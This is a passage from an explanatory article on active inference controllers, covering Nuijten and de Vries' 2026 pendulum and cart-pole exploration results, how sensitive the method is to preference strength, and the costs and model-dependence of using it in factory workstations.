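Wei also derives an upper limit on how much reward the agent loses by this approximation. The limit is lower for an agent with the information term than for one that plans as if it would learn nothing more. The reduction is small when the horizon is long. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards no larger than 1, the information term removes about 1% of the part of the limit that depends on information. The actual benefit could be much larger, since the limit describes the worst case.

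The result also requires preferences strong enough that gaining information doesn't distract the agent from its task. Multiplying the reward by ten before turning it into a preference has the same effect as cutting the weight on information to a tenth. A designer who uses active inference therefore has to set both the balance between output and energy and the balance between those two goals and gaining information.

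### Built-in exploration

The best evidence for the information terms is recent and comes from outside industry. Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models*, tested an agent on four simulated control problems, such as swinging a pendulum upright and keeping it there. The reward was the same everywhere except near the goal, so the agent couldn't use it to tell which way to go. The agent started with no data and used the same settings for every problem. The table shows the share of the tenth attempt that each method spent at the goal. PETS is an established planner that uses several learned models. In this test it also had an exploration bonus, with the weight that worked best for each problem.

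| Problem | Full agent | Same agent without information terms | PETS with a bonus | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 75% | 0% | 27% | 3% |
| Mountain car | 38% | 0% | 33% | 32% |
| Acrobot (a two-part pendulum) | 21% | 0% | 13% | 3% |
| Cart-pole | 89% | 89% | 42% | 5% |

On the tenth attempt, the agent without the information terms never reached the goal in three of the four problems, although random actions sometimes did. Once it had an accurate model of the area around its starting point, it had no reason to leave. On the mountain car, it reached the goal in five of ten runs on the first attempt, while its model was still random, but never after the second attempt. The mountain car figures in the table are weak evidence about control, because a car that rolls over the hilltop stays at the goal without further control.

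PETS needed bonus weights of 10, 1, 0.1 and 0 for the four problems, while the active inference agent needed only one preference strength. On the three problems where Nuijten and de Vries varied that strength, preferences up to ten times stronger also worked in every run. With preferences ten times weaker, only four of six runs succeeded on the pendulum and two of six on the cart-pole, because some agents kept exploring instead of staying at the goal. Nuijten and de Vries expect the right strength to change on larger problems, where there is more to learn. They also acknowledge that they gave the agent its reward function and that the preference is the exponential of that function.

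This advantage may be small in a factory. The workstation's score changes whenever output or energy use does, so a controller gets some guidance from the start. When Nuijten and de Vries used rewards that increased steadily towards the goal, the agent without information terms succeeded in all 20 runs, and the full agent in 19. The 2025 workstation paper includes no test without the information terms, so it is unclear whether they contributed anything to the 12.49%.

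Exploration also does more harm in a plant than on a simulated pendulum. An agent can learn how the workstation behaves with four machines off only by switching them off, and the factory loses the parts they would have made. Engineers could let the agent explore in a simulator instead, but it would then learn the simulator's behaviour, which may differ from the plant's.

### Predicting delayed effects

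Active inference may help more with delays. The workstation agent predicts the state of the plant 300 steps ahead and evaluates that state, so it doesn't have to reduce the weight of later effects with a discount factor or work out which of hundreds of actions caused the result. But this advantage doesn't depend on stating preferences instead of rewards. BCOOLER, the commercial cooling controller, also used no discount factor, and its designers called the goal a reward.

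Judging a policy by prediction makes it depend on the model's accuracy. The policy update changes the controller in whatever direction the model predicts is better, even where the model is wrong, much as a controller can exploit a faulty simulator. When Nuijten and de Vries put walls close to the cart in the cart-pole problem, no method succeeded in any of six runs. They traced their own agent's failure to its smooth model, which couldn't reproduce a sudden collision. Factories also have sudden changes, such as a full buffer that stops arrivals. The workstation agent evidently handled a full buffer, and its control stopped improving before its predictions did, so the model doesn't have to be perfect.

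*Real-World Robot Control by Deep Active Inference* (2025) also lists dependence on the model as one of two main obstacles to using the method on physical robots. The other is the heavy computation that planning requires, which the workstation agent largely avoids by updating a policy instead of searching for actions.
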